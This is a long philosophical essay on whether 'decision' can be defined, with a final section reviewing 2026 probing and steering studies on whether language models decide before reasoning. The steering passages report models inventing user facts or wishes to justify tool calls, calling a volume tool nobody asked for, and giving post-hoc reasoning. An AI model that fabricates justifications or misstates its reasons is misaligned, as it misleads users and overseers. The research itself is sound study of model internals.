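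The victims had nothing to do with the man in the film, so the participants can't have inferred from his choices that the victims were to blame. Thinking about choice seems to have made them more inclined to blame people in general. The case of McGuire's chairman suggested that blame may lead people to say "decided". These experiments suggest that describing what someone did as a choice can also make people more willing to blame them.

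Markus and Schwartz discuss people who stayed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Well-off observers far from the city readily concluded that these people "chose" to stay, although many had no means of leaving. A resident without a car or money for a hotel might well have decided how to get through the storm, but it is misleading to say that she decided to stay if leaving was never an option.

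### Robots that care

The same question about responsibility comes up when people judge machines. In the volume that Feltz and colleagues edited, Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall ask when people think robots have free will. They hypothesize that people look for consciousness, and especially for emotion. On this view, an agent has to care about its choices and their consequences to be free and responsible, and it can't care without being able to feel. The results tentatively supported the hypothesis.

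This may help explain why the thermostat hardly seems to make decisions, since it has no feelings about whether anyone is cold. If people believed a robot could feel regret, they would have more reason to treat its choices like a person's.

But free will is a more demanding notion than deciding. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has decided to hand it over, though many people would hesitate to say he did so freely. Someone could also deny that a robot has free will and still say it decided to turn left. So a study of free will can't directly show when people would say that a machine decides.

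McGuire's story would be a useful test of what people mean by "decided" if a computer program replaced the chairman, weighed profits against emissions and gave the instruction. People who think the program feels nothing might deny that it intended anything or was responsible for the emissions. If they still said that it decided to start the new venture, they would mean little more by "decided" than that the program selected that option. If they denied that it decided, they would be requiring something in the decider's mind, as the mental-act view does.

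## Why definitions of decision fail

Four short definitions of "decision" recur in the literature, and each gets one of the six test cases wrong. A working definition would cover every decision and nothing else, so someone could use it to check, for example, whether a program decided to start a venture.

### Selection and commitment

In 1969, Eilon described the decision process as a series of steps ending in "a selection from several available alternatives". This definition is too broad because it includes a thermostat, which selects between heating on and heating off whenever the room gets too cold or too warm.

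The Cognitive Atlas adds that the selection must be deliberate, which can mean either "on purpose" or "after deliberation". If it means "on purpose", the definition excludes the thermostat but still includes the man in the shower, because he stepped under the water on purpose and could have stayed out. If it means "after deliberation", the definition excludes both, but it also excludes the driver who decides in an instant not to run the red light. Requiring several alternatives doesn't help either. Bergstra's tenant, who is offered only one flat, can still leave the matter open, and if that counts as an alternative, people nearly always have at least two.

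Langley and colleagues treat a decision as a commitment to action. The man in the shower fits this description too. He will stay under the water until he is clean, and he'd be annoyed if someone turned off the boiler, but he never considered whether to shower today. Defining a decision as the event of becoming committed, rather than the state of being committed, doesn't help much, because people often become committed without deciding to. Suppose a woman starts a free trial of a film service without reading the terms, which commit her to twelve monthly payments. She decided to try the service, but she would be surprised to hear that she had decided to pay for a year.

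We could count only the commitments that people knowingly take on. This excludes the film service but not the man in the shower, who knows what he is doing. To exclude him too, we need something like Bergstra's requirement that a decision "terminates an episode of indecision", since he was never undecided. The resulting definition fits most of the cases, except Weisberg's habitual Cheerios. But it's hard to explain what indecision is without saying that the person hasn't decided yet.

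### Deliberation and intention

The driver, like Jimmy when he got up from the table undecided, is a counterexample to defining a decision as the end of deliberation. If the light turns green while she is still wondering whether to drive through the red, her deliberation ends without her having decided.

If we require the driver to end her deliberation by settling the matter, the settling makes this a decision, and the weighing hardly matters. McCall (1987), in *Decision*, avoids the problem by placing deciding after deliberation. He argues that the ability to weigh courses of action "and then to decide on one of them" sets humans and the higher animals apart from other creatures. On this account, the driver weighed but didn't decide, which seems right. But the account only explains when deciding happens, not what it is.

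Defining a decision as forming an intention is closest to Mele's view, and it fits the diner well. It fits the committee badly because a committee, like the panel of judges, can decide something that most of its members never intended. If four of the seven who voted to close the library did so only to please their party and hoped to lose, the committee still decided to close it.

We might reply that the committee has an intention of its own, as List and Pettit's work on groups suggests. But then we have to explain what that intention is, and the easiest answer is whatever the committee has decided to do. Alternatively, we could restrict the definition to individuals.

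McCall's comparison of a jury with a judge shows that the definition needs another restriction. The jury decides that the defendant is guilty, and the judge decides to sentence him to 20 years. Only the judge forms an intention about what to do with him. McCall calls the jury's decision cognitive and the judge's practical, and he limits his paper to practical decisions. That limit is sensible for a paper, but a definition that excludes the decisions of juries and committees does not define "decision" in general. The restricted definition is also still too broad unless we add, as Mele does, that the person must form the intention actively, and Mele's opponents dispute what "actively" means here.

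### Going round in a circle

The terms "indecision", "settling" and "actively forming an intention" help to repair the definitions, but each is nearly as hard to explain as "decision". Bergstra notices this problem. He says that a decision is an act or event of deciding, but that this can't serve as a definition until someone has defined deciding.

Bergstra also finds a circularity that he doesn't know how to remove. A decision needs a decider, and not everything can be one. But to know what can be a decider, we must know what a decision is. He compares this with defining a country and its inhabitants. To understand a country as a social structure, you need the idea of an inhabitant, and an inhabitant is someone who lives in a country.

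According to Bergstra, a decider has the power to make a certain set of decisions at any given time, and making one of them can change the set. For example, someone who spends nearly all her cash on an expensive house loses the power to make many other decisions that cost money. This is a helpful description of deciders, but using it to define "decision" would be circular because it relies on that word. Bergstra's own definition ignores this circularity and places no limits on who or what can be the decider.

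Circular definitions like this one can sometimes be useful. Someone who already has a rough idea of countries and inhabitants may understand both better by seeing how they are related. But this definition of deciding doesn't help someone tell whether a thermostat decides, because they would first have to know whether it is a decider.

### One word for an event and its result

Perhaps the definitions fail because the noun "decision" can refer to an act or to its result, which Bergstra calls process-product ambiguity. Other nouns also vary in whether they refer to a process or its result. A collision is an event, while an inscription is what remains after someone has inscribed something. "Pollution" usually refers to the result of many acts of polluting, but sometimes to the consequences of a single event.

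Bergstra uses "decision" only for the act of deciding, much as "collision" names an event. He admits that this won't work everywhere, because designers, for example, can write down a design decision and revise it. He also distinguishes the decision process from decision making. A committee's decision process includes booking the room and ordering the sandwiches, but its decision making includes only the steps that influence the outcome, such as collecting evidence. Decision taking is the final stage of decision making.

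If he is right, we should expect the short definitions to conflict even when everyone agrees about what happened. The end of deliberation is an event, a commitment lasts after the event, and a selection can be either the act of selecting or the thing selected. Computer scientists add another use when they call a problem decidable if a computer could always work out the answer. Bergstra would describe working out the answer as making a choice, because the computer does it without intending any further effect.

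The ambiguity can't fully explain why "decision" is hard to define. The verb "decide" doesn't refer to a document, yet people still hesitate over whether the driver decided to brake. Mele and Strawson agree that they are discussing an event but still disagree about the diner. "Translation" has the same ambiguity, since a translation can take a year and can also weigh two pounds, but translating isn't particularly hard to define. Ambiguity would look like a much better explanation if people stopped disagreeing about the driver once they knew that the question was about an event.

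### Typical cases without a common core

Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that games have no single feature in common. Board games resemble card games in some ways, and card games resemble ball games in others, much as members of a family resemble one another in different ways. If decisions are like that, every short definition will pick out a feature that some decisions lack.

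Hampton (1981), in *An investigation of the nature of abstract concepts*, tested a version of this idea. He calls a concept polymorphous if things belong to it by having enough features from a set, with no single feature required. He examined eight concepts, including a crime, a belief, a rule and a just decision.

Hampton first asked 32 undergraduates to list features that might affect whether each term applied to something. Nine other people then produced examples and non-examples. Five judges sorted these into typical examples, atypical examples, related non-examples and unrelated non-examples, and Hampton kept four of each. Four students per concept rated how far each item had each feature, from 2 to −2, and Hampton added up the ratings. If the concept is polymorphous, typical examples should score highest, followed by atypical ones, with unrelated non-examples lowest.

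He measured the misfit by counting how many times neighbouring examples would have to swap places to put the four groups in the right order. Science needed only 2 swaps, while a work of art and a crime needed 3 each. A kind of work needed 6 and a just decision 7, which Hampton considered a reasonably good fit. Belief, instinct and rule did much worse, with 12, 16 and 21. Some of the scores for a just decision, out of a possible 128, were:

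| Example | How the judges classed it | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Freeing an innocent person | Typical | 82 |
| Giving financial aid to a petty thief | Atypical | 21 |
| Tossing a coin to decide an argument | Related non-example | −4 |
| Declaring war in 1939 | Atypical | −16 |
| The death sentence | Atypical | −43 |
| A pimple | Unrelated non-example | −94 |

Only two of the sixteen features held for all eight examples of a just decision, and fairness was not one of them. The two were that someone makes the decision, which all 32 undergraduates had listed, and that it rests on moral principles, which five had listed.

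This result is of limited help in defining "decision", because most of the features people listed concern justice, such as being impartial, being legal and punishing wrong. The diner needs none of these to decide on the stew. The coin toss was a non-example of a just decision, so we can't tell whether the judges thought it was a decision at all. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with plain "decision" to find out whether it has the same structure.

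The concepts that fitted badly in Hampton's study were mostly those for which people found it hard to think of features or choose examples. The judges rated "a just decision" 4.0 out of 5 for difficulty, higher than any other concept except "a rule". Hampton concludes that nobody has convincingly shown that abstract concepts in general have this structure. He also suspects that a list of features may leave out how the features are related. Such a list could look much the same for someone who hesitates, settles on the stew and orders it as for someone who orders it automatically and only then starts hesitating, although the first person has decided on the stew and the second may have decided nothing.

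The idea predicts the pattern in the six cases fairly well. The diner has options, reasons, hesitation and an intention, and nobody doubts that she decides. The driver and the shopper each have some of these, and people are unsure whether they decide. But a concept can have better and worse examples and still have a definition. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate some odd numbers as better examples of an odd number than others, though all odd numbers are equally odd. So people's uncertainty about the driver doesn't show that decisions lack a common feature. It would count against the idea if someone found a feature that all decisions share and nothing else has, or if the number of features in a case failed to predict how readily people call it a decision.

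### Overrated understanding

Perhaps people never understood the word "decision" as well as they thought. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a similar illusion about explanations in 2002. They asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood various things, such as how a zip works, then to write a detailed explanation and rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. Mills and Keil report in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (2004) that adults judge their knowledge of procedures, stories and facts much more accurately than their understanding of how things work.

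It isn't obvious whether the meaning of a word is more like a mechanism or a fact, so Kominsky and Keil (2014), in *Overestimation of Knowledge About Word Meanings*, ran four experiments on words. In the first two, children and adults consistently overestimated their knowledge of word meanings, young children more so. In the third, adults were well aware that they could get knowledge from others. In the fourth, adults judged themselves accurately on a different language task, which ruled out general overconfidence as the explanation.

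Their own explanation is that people underestimate how much they rely on outside sources to determine exactly what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, for example, wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech but could still use both words, because other people know the difference.

This explains why people are surprised that they can't define "decision", but not why Powell and Eilon couldn't find a definition that others accept. A botanist can say what an elm is, but Mele, Bergstra and Powell give different answers about what a decision is. If the trouble were only that ordinary speakers rely on experts, the experts should agree more than they do.

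An experimenter could ask people to rate how well they understand "decision", define it, and then rate their understanding again. But a drop would be hard to interpret. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which trying to explain one thing made people think they knew less about very different things. After explaining how a zip works, for instance, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. So someone who fails to define "decision" may lower her rating because the attempt has made her more modest in general. The experimenter would therefore need to compare "decision" with words that people define more easily, such as "triangle", and see whether the rating for "decision" falls further.

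"Decision" may also be hard to define because people don't share a single meaning of it. Piantadosi, Kidd and their colleagues collected people's judgements of similarity and features for words in two domains. They estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning, and found that people are unaware of this variation. If "decision" varies as much, a definition that fits what one speaker means by it may not fit what another means.

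If so, each speaker should answer consistently, with some always counting the driver as deciding and others never doing so. If the same speaker changes her mind from day to day, or doesn't know what to say, the vagueness is in her own concept. Kriegel's uncertainty about the Cheerios seems closer to this second case, though he is only one person.

### Are any words different?

Perhaps "decision" is hard to define because nearly every word is. Fodor, Garrett and colleagues argued in *Against definitions* (1980) that theories of language do better without definitions. The dispute is about concepts that single words express. In *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (1999), Laurence and Margolis contrast the concept "bird" with the concept "birds that eat reddish worms early in the morning", which obviously has parts.

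Pitt (1999), in *In defense of definitions*, sets out the arguments against definitions before answering them. One is that if words have definitions, people presumably understand a word by recovering its definition, so words with more complicated definitions should affect people's performance in understanding sentences. Fodor and colleagues found no such effect in their experiments.

Another argument concerns inference. If Max is a bachelor, it follows that Max is a man, and we can explain this by defining a bachelor as an unmarried man. If the sky is blue, it follows that the sky is coloured, but we can't explain this by defining blue as coloured plus some further feature, because the only thing that distinguishes blue things from other coloured things is that they are blue.

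"Decide" may be hard to define in the same way as "blue". Mele holds that anyone who decides to order the stew comes to intend to order it, but that someone can come to intend this without deciding to. A definition would have to say what deciding adds to coming to intend, which is hard to do without mentioning deciding again. The comparison is imperfect because many people who read about McGuire's chairman said that he decided on something he didn't intend. But it would explain why each attempt to repair a definition ends up using a word such as "settling".

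Pitt argues that most of the conclusions Fodor and colleagues drew don't follow. On his view, a word's meaning can have structure even if the word has no definition. He calls a word primitive if nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions for applying it, and simple if its meaning has no structure. Colour words may be primitive but not simple. If "decide" is also primitive but not simple, we can still work out much about what deciding involves, such as whether the person must have been unsettled beforehand, without expecting to define it.

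A general shortage of definitions would explain why "decision" is hard to define, but not why speakers hesitate over ordinary cases, such as whether the driver decided to brake. Few people could define "tiger", but they can easily recognize one. This explanation would also be less convincing if closely related verbs, such as "promise", "vote" and "appoint", turned out to have definitions that survive counterexamples.

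### Is the concept basic?

A concept might have no definition because it is too basic to explain in simpler terms. Bergstra thinks this is probably true of "meaning", "important" and "choice", but he denies that it is true of "decision".

Bergstra considers the suggestion that a decision is a choice that matters for the future of whoever makes it. "Decision" would then be what he calls almost primitive, a new name for a choice that meets an extra requirement, like a word for a used car that is for sale. He rejects the suggestion because he thinks choosing and deciding differ much more than this. For him, a decision requires more than an outcome and a process that involved a choice, so he builds the concept from simpler parts, such as a role and a recorded outcome.

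If someone can build our ordinary concept of a decision from simpler parts, it isn't basic. But the concept Bergstra builds excludes a diner's selection from a menu, so he shows only that people can construct a useful concept and call it "decision", not that the ordinary concept is made from the same parts.

If the ordinary concept of a decision were basic, we would expect every attempt to define it to use a near-synonym, as the four above roughly do. We would also expect children to learn it early, from examples. Coffman cites research suggesting that toddlers typically lack the concept, but this is only slight evidence against its being basic, because a basic concept could still take time to learn. Stronger evidence would be that children grasp deciding only after they understand wanting, knowing and intending, and by combining these concepts.

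### Describing a mind and assigning responsibility

The last explanation is that people use "decide" both to describe what happened in someone's mind and to identify who must answer for what was done. In the diner's case, both uses apply to the same person at the same moment. In other cases they don't apply together. People who said that the chairman decided to increase emissions may have meant that he must answer for the increase, without describing what happened in his mind.

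Bergstra describes a decision as the action of an agent who is responsible for it, but he also sees that responsibility needn't follow the real cause. Suppose a town's finance director cuts the library budget so deeply in January that by June the head of libraries has to close the Mill Road branch. She signs the order, and people may hold her responsible, but the finance director's earlier decision explains the closure much better. "Who decided to close the library?" then has two reasonable answers, and a definition written to give one of them will look wrong to someone who wanted the other.

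This explanation fits the failures better than the general ones do. Mele's definition concerns the mind, and it works worst for committees, where people mainly want to know who is answerable. Bergstra's suits organisations that need to know who is answerable, and it works worst for the smoker who silently resolves to stop. If "decide" were used for only one of these purposes, one of the two definitions should have worked much better.

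A simple experiment could test this explanation. Two groups would hear the same story about the driver who sees the light turn red and brakes, but in the second group's version the car behind crashes into her and a passenger is hurt. What goes on in her mind is the same in both versions. If more people in the second group say that she decided to brake, responsibility affects how people use the word "decide". If the groups answer alike, even when they differ about how much she is to blame, the explanation becomes much less plausible.

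Answerability can't explain every case. A shopper who takes the left-hand of two tins of tomatoes will never have to answer for it, yet people still hesitate over whether she decided to take it. The idea that decisions have typical features, but no single feature common to all of them, explains this case better, because she has the typical options but lacks the typical reason to prefer one. The two explanations are compatible, since being answerable could be one of the typical features. Together they explain most of the hesitation, and the ambiguity of the noun "decision" explains some of the disagreement among specialists.

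### Water and jade

The failure of these definitions doesn't show that there is no single thing to define. People recognised water long before they could define it. They might have defined it as a clear liquid that people can drink, which excludes ice and muddy rivers and includes gin. Water was still one kind of thing, and chemists discovered that it is made of hydrogen and oxygen, which no one could have learned by repairing the definition.

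So the four failures don't show that decisions have nothing in common. Researchers might discover a brain event that happens whenever, and only when, a person decides. The rapid switch that Luo and colleagues found in rats is a candidate. If the same switch occurred in the diner and in the driver who is tempted to go through, but not in the man in the shower, we would have some reason to think that deciding is one kind of event, whatever definition people had been using.

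People long called two minerals "jade" because they look alike and carvers used them in similar ways. In the nineteenth century, chemical analysis showed that they are different substances, now known as jadeite and nephrite. "Decision" could easily be like "jade" when applied to committees, because a committee's decision need not correspond to a switch in any one brain. If the committee and the diner have anything in common, it must be what their decisions do, such as closing a question so that others can act.

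The comparison with water also assumes that people would let a discovery correct them. A chemist can persuade us that a clear liquid in a glass isn't water. But suppose a recording showed that the switch in the diner's brain came ten seconds after she ordered the stew. She might well insist that she had already decided when she ordered, and conclude that the researchers had found something other than her decision.

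## Whether language models decide

Researchers can give a language model, a program that writes text a small piece at a time, the same request a hundred times. They can also read every number inside it and change one step to see what happens. Nobody can make the diner repeat her evening and order again with one thought changed. If deciding is an event inside the decider, language models should therefore be an unusually good place to look for it, provided they decide at all.

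The question arises because companies now connect language models to tools. A model can search the web, send an email or run a program by writing a command that other software carries out. If someone asks such a system to play a song, it may call a tool or reply that it can't help, and either way people will readily say that it decided to do so.

### How a model comes to an action

The core of a language model is a network of calculations whose settings come from training. The network takes the text so far and calculates a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Then the process repeats. A tool call is also text, written in a format that other software recognises.

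The probability of a token with score s is

exp(s/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the scores sⱼ of all the candidates. T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that only two continuations are in play, one that begins a tool call, with a score of 2.0, and one that begins a refusal, with a score of 1.6.

| Temperature | Tool call | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
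| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |

At temperature 1, exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.6) is 4.95, so the tool call has a probability of 7.39 out of 12.34, or 60%. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4.0 and 3.2, which widens the gap between them. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring option approaches 100%.

To make the draw, the software can generate a random number between 0 and 1 and start the tool call if the number is below the tool call's probability. If the number is 0.65, the system refuses at temperature 1 and calls the tool at temperature 0.5. The network's scores are the same in both cases, and the outcomes differ only because the operator set a different temperature.

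Many models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before the answer or action. A draw made much earlier than the action may then matter most. Suppose the reasoning opens with a list of the available tools 60% of the time and with a doubt about whether any tool fits the other 40%. The model calls a tool 90% of the time after the list and 10% of the time after the doubt. Before the model writes anything, the chance of a call is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Once the software has drawn the opening, the chance is either 0.9 or 0.1.

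### What does the selecting?

The network scores every possible next token but doesn't select one. The sampler selects one by a random draw based on those scores, and it works the same way whatever the tokens mean. So if anything selects a tool call for a reason, it is the whole system.

A random draw can arguably be part of a decision. In the accumulation model of the observer watching moving dots, noise can determine which bound the evidence reaches, and nobody concludes that the noise made the decision. In a language model, the noise comes from a few lines of code outside the network. It's hard to see why its location should matter, since engineers could build the same randomness into the network without changing what the system does. The network can also respond to what the sampler has drawn. If an unlikely token takes the reasoning in a strange direction, the network may correct it in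 the next few sentences.

Some systems don't use sampling. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, built agents that operate 157 tools for medical imaging and biomedical research without generating any text. A "decision model" reads a request and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Ordinary code handles the remaining steps, such as declining a request if the model gives a probability below 0.5 that the chosen tool can do what the user wants. The best of these agents picked the right tool, or correctly declined, for 97.0% of 1,952 requests.

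Despite the model's name, the code makes the selection here, using the model's judgement. If the model returns 0.48, the system declines. If a programmer lowered the threshold to 0.45, the system would go ahead, even though the model's judgement would be the same.

### What each view would require

On the selection view, a language model together with its sampler makes a decision each time it selects one continuation from many. The thermostat met this standard just as easily, so meeting it tells us little about language models.

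On the public-commitment view, a decision requires a role, a recorded outcome and explicit intentions. An employer can give a system a role, and the system's log can record the outcome. Bergstra, who thinks that software agents typically choose without deciding, would still question whether the system has explicit intentions.

On the no-separate-act view, a model decides if it weighs considerations and ends up with an intention. On the mental-act view, the model must also form the intention itself, and Mele would normally require it to have been unsettled about what to do beforehand. Nobody can yet tell a formed intention from an acquired one in a recording of a human brain, so it would be surprising if someone could do it for a model.

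Three of the four views therefore require an intention, and researchers can at least look for a state that does what an intention does. Several studies from 2026 seem to have found one, and some of them report that models "decide" before they reason. But a model's choice may be predictable from its internal state, and that state may cause the choice, without the model having committed itself. Suppose the diner comes in from the snow, shivering. Her waiter can predict that she will order the stew, and the cold may even be the cause, if she would have had the fish on a warm day. Yet she hasn't decided on anything when she sits down.

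### Predicting the choice

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether models that reason in writing choose before or after writing out their reasoning. They tested two fairly small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of questions, When2Call and BFCL. Each question contains a request and usually some tools, and the model either calls a tool or doesn't.

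They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's choice from its activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network calculates. They scored the probe by a standard measure, the chance that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing would score 0.5. Just before the model wrote its first word of reasoning, the probe scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The score dipped early in the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end.

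The probe's prediction before the reasoning agreed with its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time, and the later prediction almost always matched what the model did. These results are impressive, but the prediction may still have changed in up to a fifth of cases. The probe may also have detected something about the request rather than a decision. Some When2Call questions come with no tools, and a probe that detected only this would do well on them.

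To guard against this problem, Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, compared their probes with classifiers that used only the text. They gave Qwen3-8B the beginnings of group conversations, and at each point the model had to speak or stay silent. Silence counts as a choice here, as it did when Magic Johnson decided not to shoot. Before the model reasoned, the probe scored 0.664, barely above the 0.631 achieved from the text alone. After the model reasoned, the probe scored 0.976. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model forms its choice while reasoning.

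In a version of the model trained to answer immediately, a probe could read the choice from the prompt with a score of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. So training can change when a choice becomes readable. The score of 0.976 at the end of the reasoning calls for some caution, because by then a model has often written which way it is leaning, and the probe may be reading that.

How well a model's answer can be predicted before it reasons also depends on the task. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models on questions with two possible answers. When the question was whether a sentence contained an anachronism, probes predicted the answer before the reasoning with scores of 0.988 or higher for every model. When it was whether a conclusion followed from some premises, the scores were between 0.69 and 0.88. Written reasoning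 made little difference to most models' accuracy on the anachronism questions, but it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the logic questions from 65% to 90%. Models often seem to have an answer at once when they don't need to work it out.

These questions are all about what is true or acceptable, so answering one is more like deciding that something is so than deciding to do something. Cox and colleagues suggest that their probes pick up general concepts, such as "implausible", rather than a representation of the answer itself. If they are right, the probes detect something closer to the diner's judgement that the fish smells off than to her decision on the stew.

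In the main experiment of *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer at once, rather than using probes. When the task was to pick a tool, the answer the model gave without any reasoning stayed the same throughout in 87% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. When the task was to give a numerical answer in mathematics, it stayed the same in only 8% to 31%. Averaged over all the tasks, Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens after its forced answer last changed.

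This method shows what a model would answer if someone stopped it, which isn't quite what the paper's title claims. A diner whose waiter demanded an order every ten seconds might say "the stew" each time and still be making up her mind.

### The answer or the next word?

When a model weighs several candidates in writing, its activations just before it names one must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe for the final answer may therefore be detecting the next name instead. To distinguish these possibilities, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes at the same points in the text, one for the candidate the model was about to name and one for its final answer.

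Their main test used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it hadn't yet named the right one but went on to give it as its answer. These were the proportions that the probes got right, with the chance level in brackets:

| Model | Candidate about to be named | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
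| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

The probes could predict which candidate was coming next but were poor at predicting which one the model would settle on. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy on the final answer was still at chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, and reached 86% one token before. Someone who saw only the 86% figure might well have reported that the model had decided.

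To check whether the probe was simply bad at finding answers, Han and colleagues added an artificial trace of the final answer to Qwen3.5-4B's activations. With the trace at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.221 to 0.317. So the probe could find an answer stored in that form, but the model may store its answers in another form.

They also report a counterexample to their own result. They tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with probes that read all of the reasoning so far. Over 467 questions, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628, and the probe for the next option mentioned beat its baseline by only 0.230. The first probe could read the final answer even before the model had referred to any option. It was tracking the model's answer rather than the correct one. On the 102 questions that the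 model got wrong, it gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time.

These experiments differ in the model, the task, the kind of probe and the points in the text probed. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but some of their probes failed to train, so they can't say what reverses the result. The pattern Cox found suggests one explanation. Without written reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on the puzzles, so there may have been no early answer to find, whereas a model can often answer a question about academic knowledge straight away.

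Han and colleagues summarise other work from 2026 that is similarly divided. Boppana and colleagues could read the final answers to easy multiple-choice questions early, and Scalena and colleagues found a sharp "commitment boundary" within the reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that precise answers become readable only a step or two before the end.

### Changing the choice

Researchers use steering to test whether what the probe reads also affects the choice. They add something to a model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations from before the reasoning in cases with a tool call, then subtracted the average for cases without one. Adding this difference to the activations should push the model towards a call, and subtracting it should push the model away.

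They tried this on 100 new cases in each direction and report that it reversed between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the test. At the strongest setting, with written reasoning, the results were:

| Model and test | Pushed away from a call | Pushed towards a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
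| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction of similar size taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, and this reversed no choices. The effect therefore doesn't come just from disturbing the model.

The reasoning often followed the direction of the steering. In one case the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. The model explained that it couldn't play songs when it wasn't steered, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering had produced a call. In 53 of these the model had invented facts, values or wishes of the user to support the call, and in the other five it had noticed an obstacle and dismissed it. When the researchers steered this model away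 from calling a tool, its reasoning more often became long and hesitant.

This is good evidence that the direction affects the choice and that a model's stated reasons can be unreliable. It is weaker evidence that the model chose before it reasoned, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model was writing. The steering could have worked by changing the reasoning slightly at every step. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned. On When2Call, at the strongest setting, steering towards a tool call succeeded 62% of the time with reasoning and 29% without. That difference would be surprising if the model had already chosen and its reasoning had no effect on the choice.

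Cox and colleagues also steered models throughout their responses, including the final answers. They changed more answers with the direction their probe had found than with random directions of the same size, and they too saw models invent support, such as the claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Sometimes a model stated correct premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, which suggests that steering doesn't always work through the written reasoning. They leave open whether they were altering an early commitment or just pushing the model towards certain words at the end. In a model trained to reason, their steering changed few answers.

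The causal test by Han and colleagues failed. Before steering at other points, they checked whether steering at the place where the model writes its answer could change that answer. It never did in 400 attempts, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment. They then tried a cruder intervention, replacing the model's whole internal state at one layer, just before it named one candidate, with its state from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing. This test was exploratory, but it suggests that what a model is about to mention can change without changing what it will conclude.

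### Has the model committed itself?

A woman who has decided to sell her car stops comparing repair quotes, starts looking for a buyer, and won't reconsider without a new reason. If a model has committed itself to a tool call, it should likewise plan around the call and no longer be swayed by weak considerations. Predicting the call doesn't show that the model has committed itself, just as predicting a movement from earlier brain activity didn't show that the students in Libet's experiments had already decided.

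One result counts against early commitment, at least for some tasks. Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with a misleading version. On the anachronism questions, this changed more than half of the answers in every model. These were the questions on which probes could read the answer almost perfectly beforehand, and deleting the reasoning altogether changed no more than a fifth of the answers. So each model had a default answer that it would usually give if nothing interfered, but an argument for the other side often overturned it. That looks more like a leaning than a commitment. (A person might also change her mind if she found a persuasive argument in her own handwriting, so the result isn't decisive.)

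Running the same request many times would help show whether a model commits to an action before it starts to respond. Before the model samples its first token, its activations are essentially the same on every run. If it calls the tool in 60 runs out of 100 and refuses in the other 40, those activations can't have determined which it would do. Early commitment is possible only for requests on which nearly all the runs agree, and even then agreement doesn't prove it. Few people have ever decided not to drink bleach, but most would refuse a glass of it every time they were offered one.

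A better test would look for what Luo and colleagues found in rats, where clicks stopped having any effect once the brain activity had switched. Researchers could insert a weak reason against the tool call, for example that the tool is a little slow, at different points in the reasoning. If it swayed the model up to a certain point and not afterwards, that point would be a good candidate for the moment of commitment. They would also have to rule out that the model had by then written so much in favour of the call that one more sentence made no difference.

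The experiments so far support the claims that some choices are predictable before any reasoning and that activations along the directions the probes find can influence those choices. They don't establish that the model has committed itself before it reasons. They may also be measuring the wrong thing, since a state that lasts for a few hundred tokens is a very limited form of intention compared with a person's intention to visit Paris in July.

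### Martela's case from behaviour

Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, thinks we can settle the matter without looking inside. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* presents his 2025 argument that some agents built on language models have what he calls functional free will. It goes roughly like this:

1. Something has free will if it has goals and acts on them, has genuine alternatives, and controls what it does.
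2. To find out whether it meets these conditions, we should observe it and ask whether we have to assume that it does in order to understand and predict its behaviour.
3. For some agents built on language models, we do have to assume this.
4. So those agents have functional free will.

The second step draws on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Christian List. Martela's main real example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Such agents combine a language model with memory and components for planning and acting. They set their own goals, plan how to reach them and adjust their tactics when something goes wrong. His other example, an assassin drone called Spitenik, is fictional. Martela doesn't claim that these agents are conscious or that their intentions alter physical chains of cause and effect.

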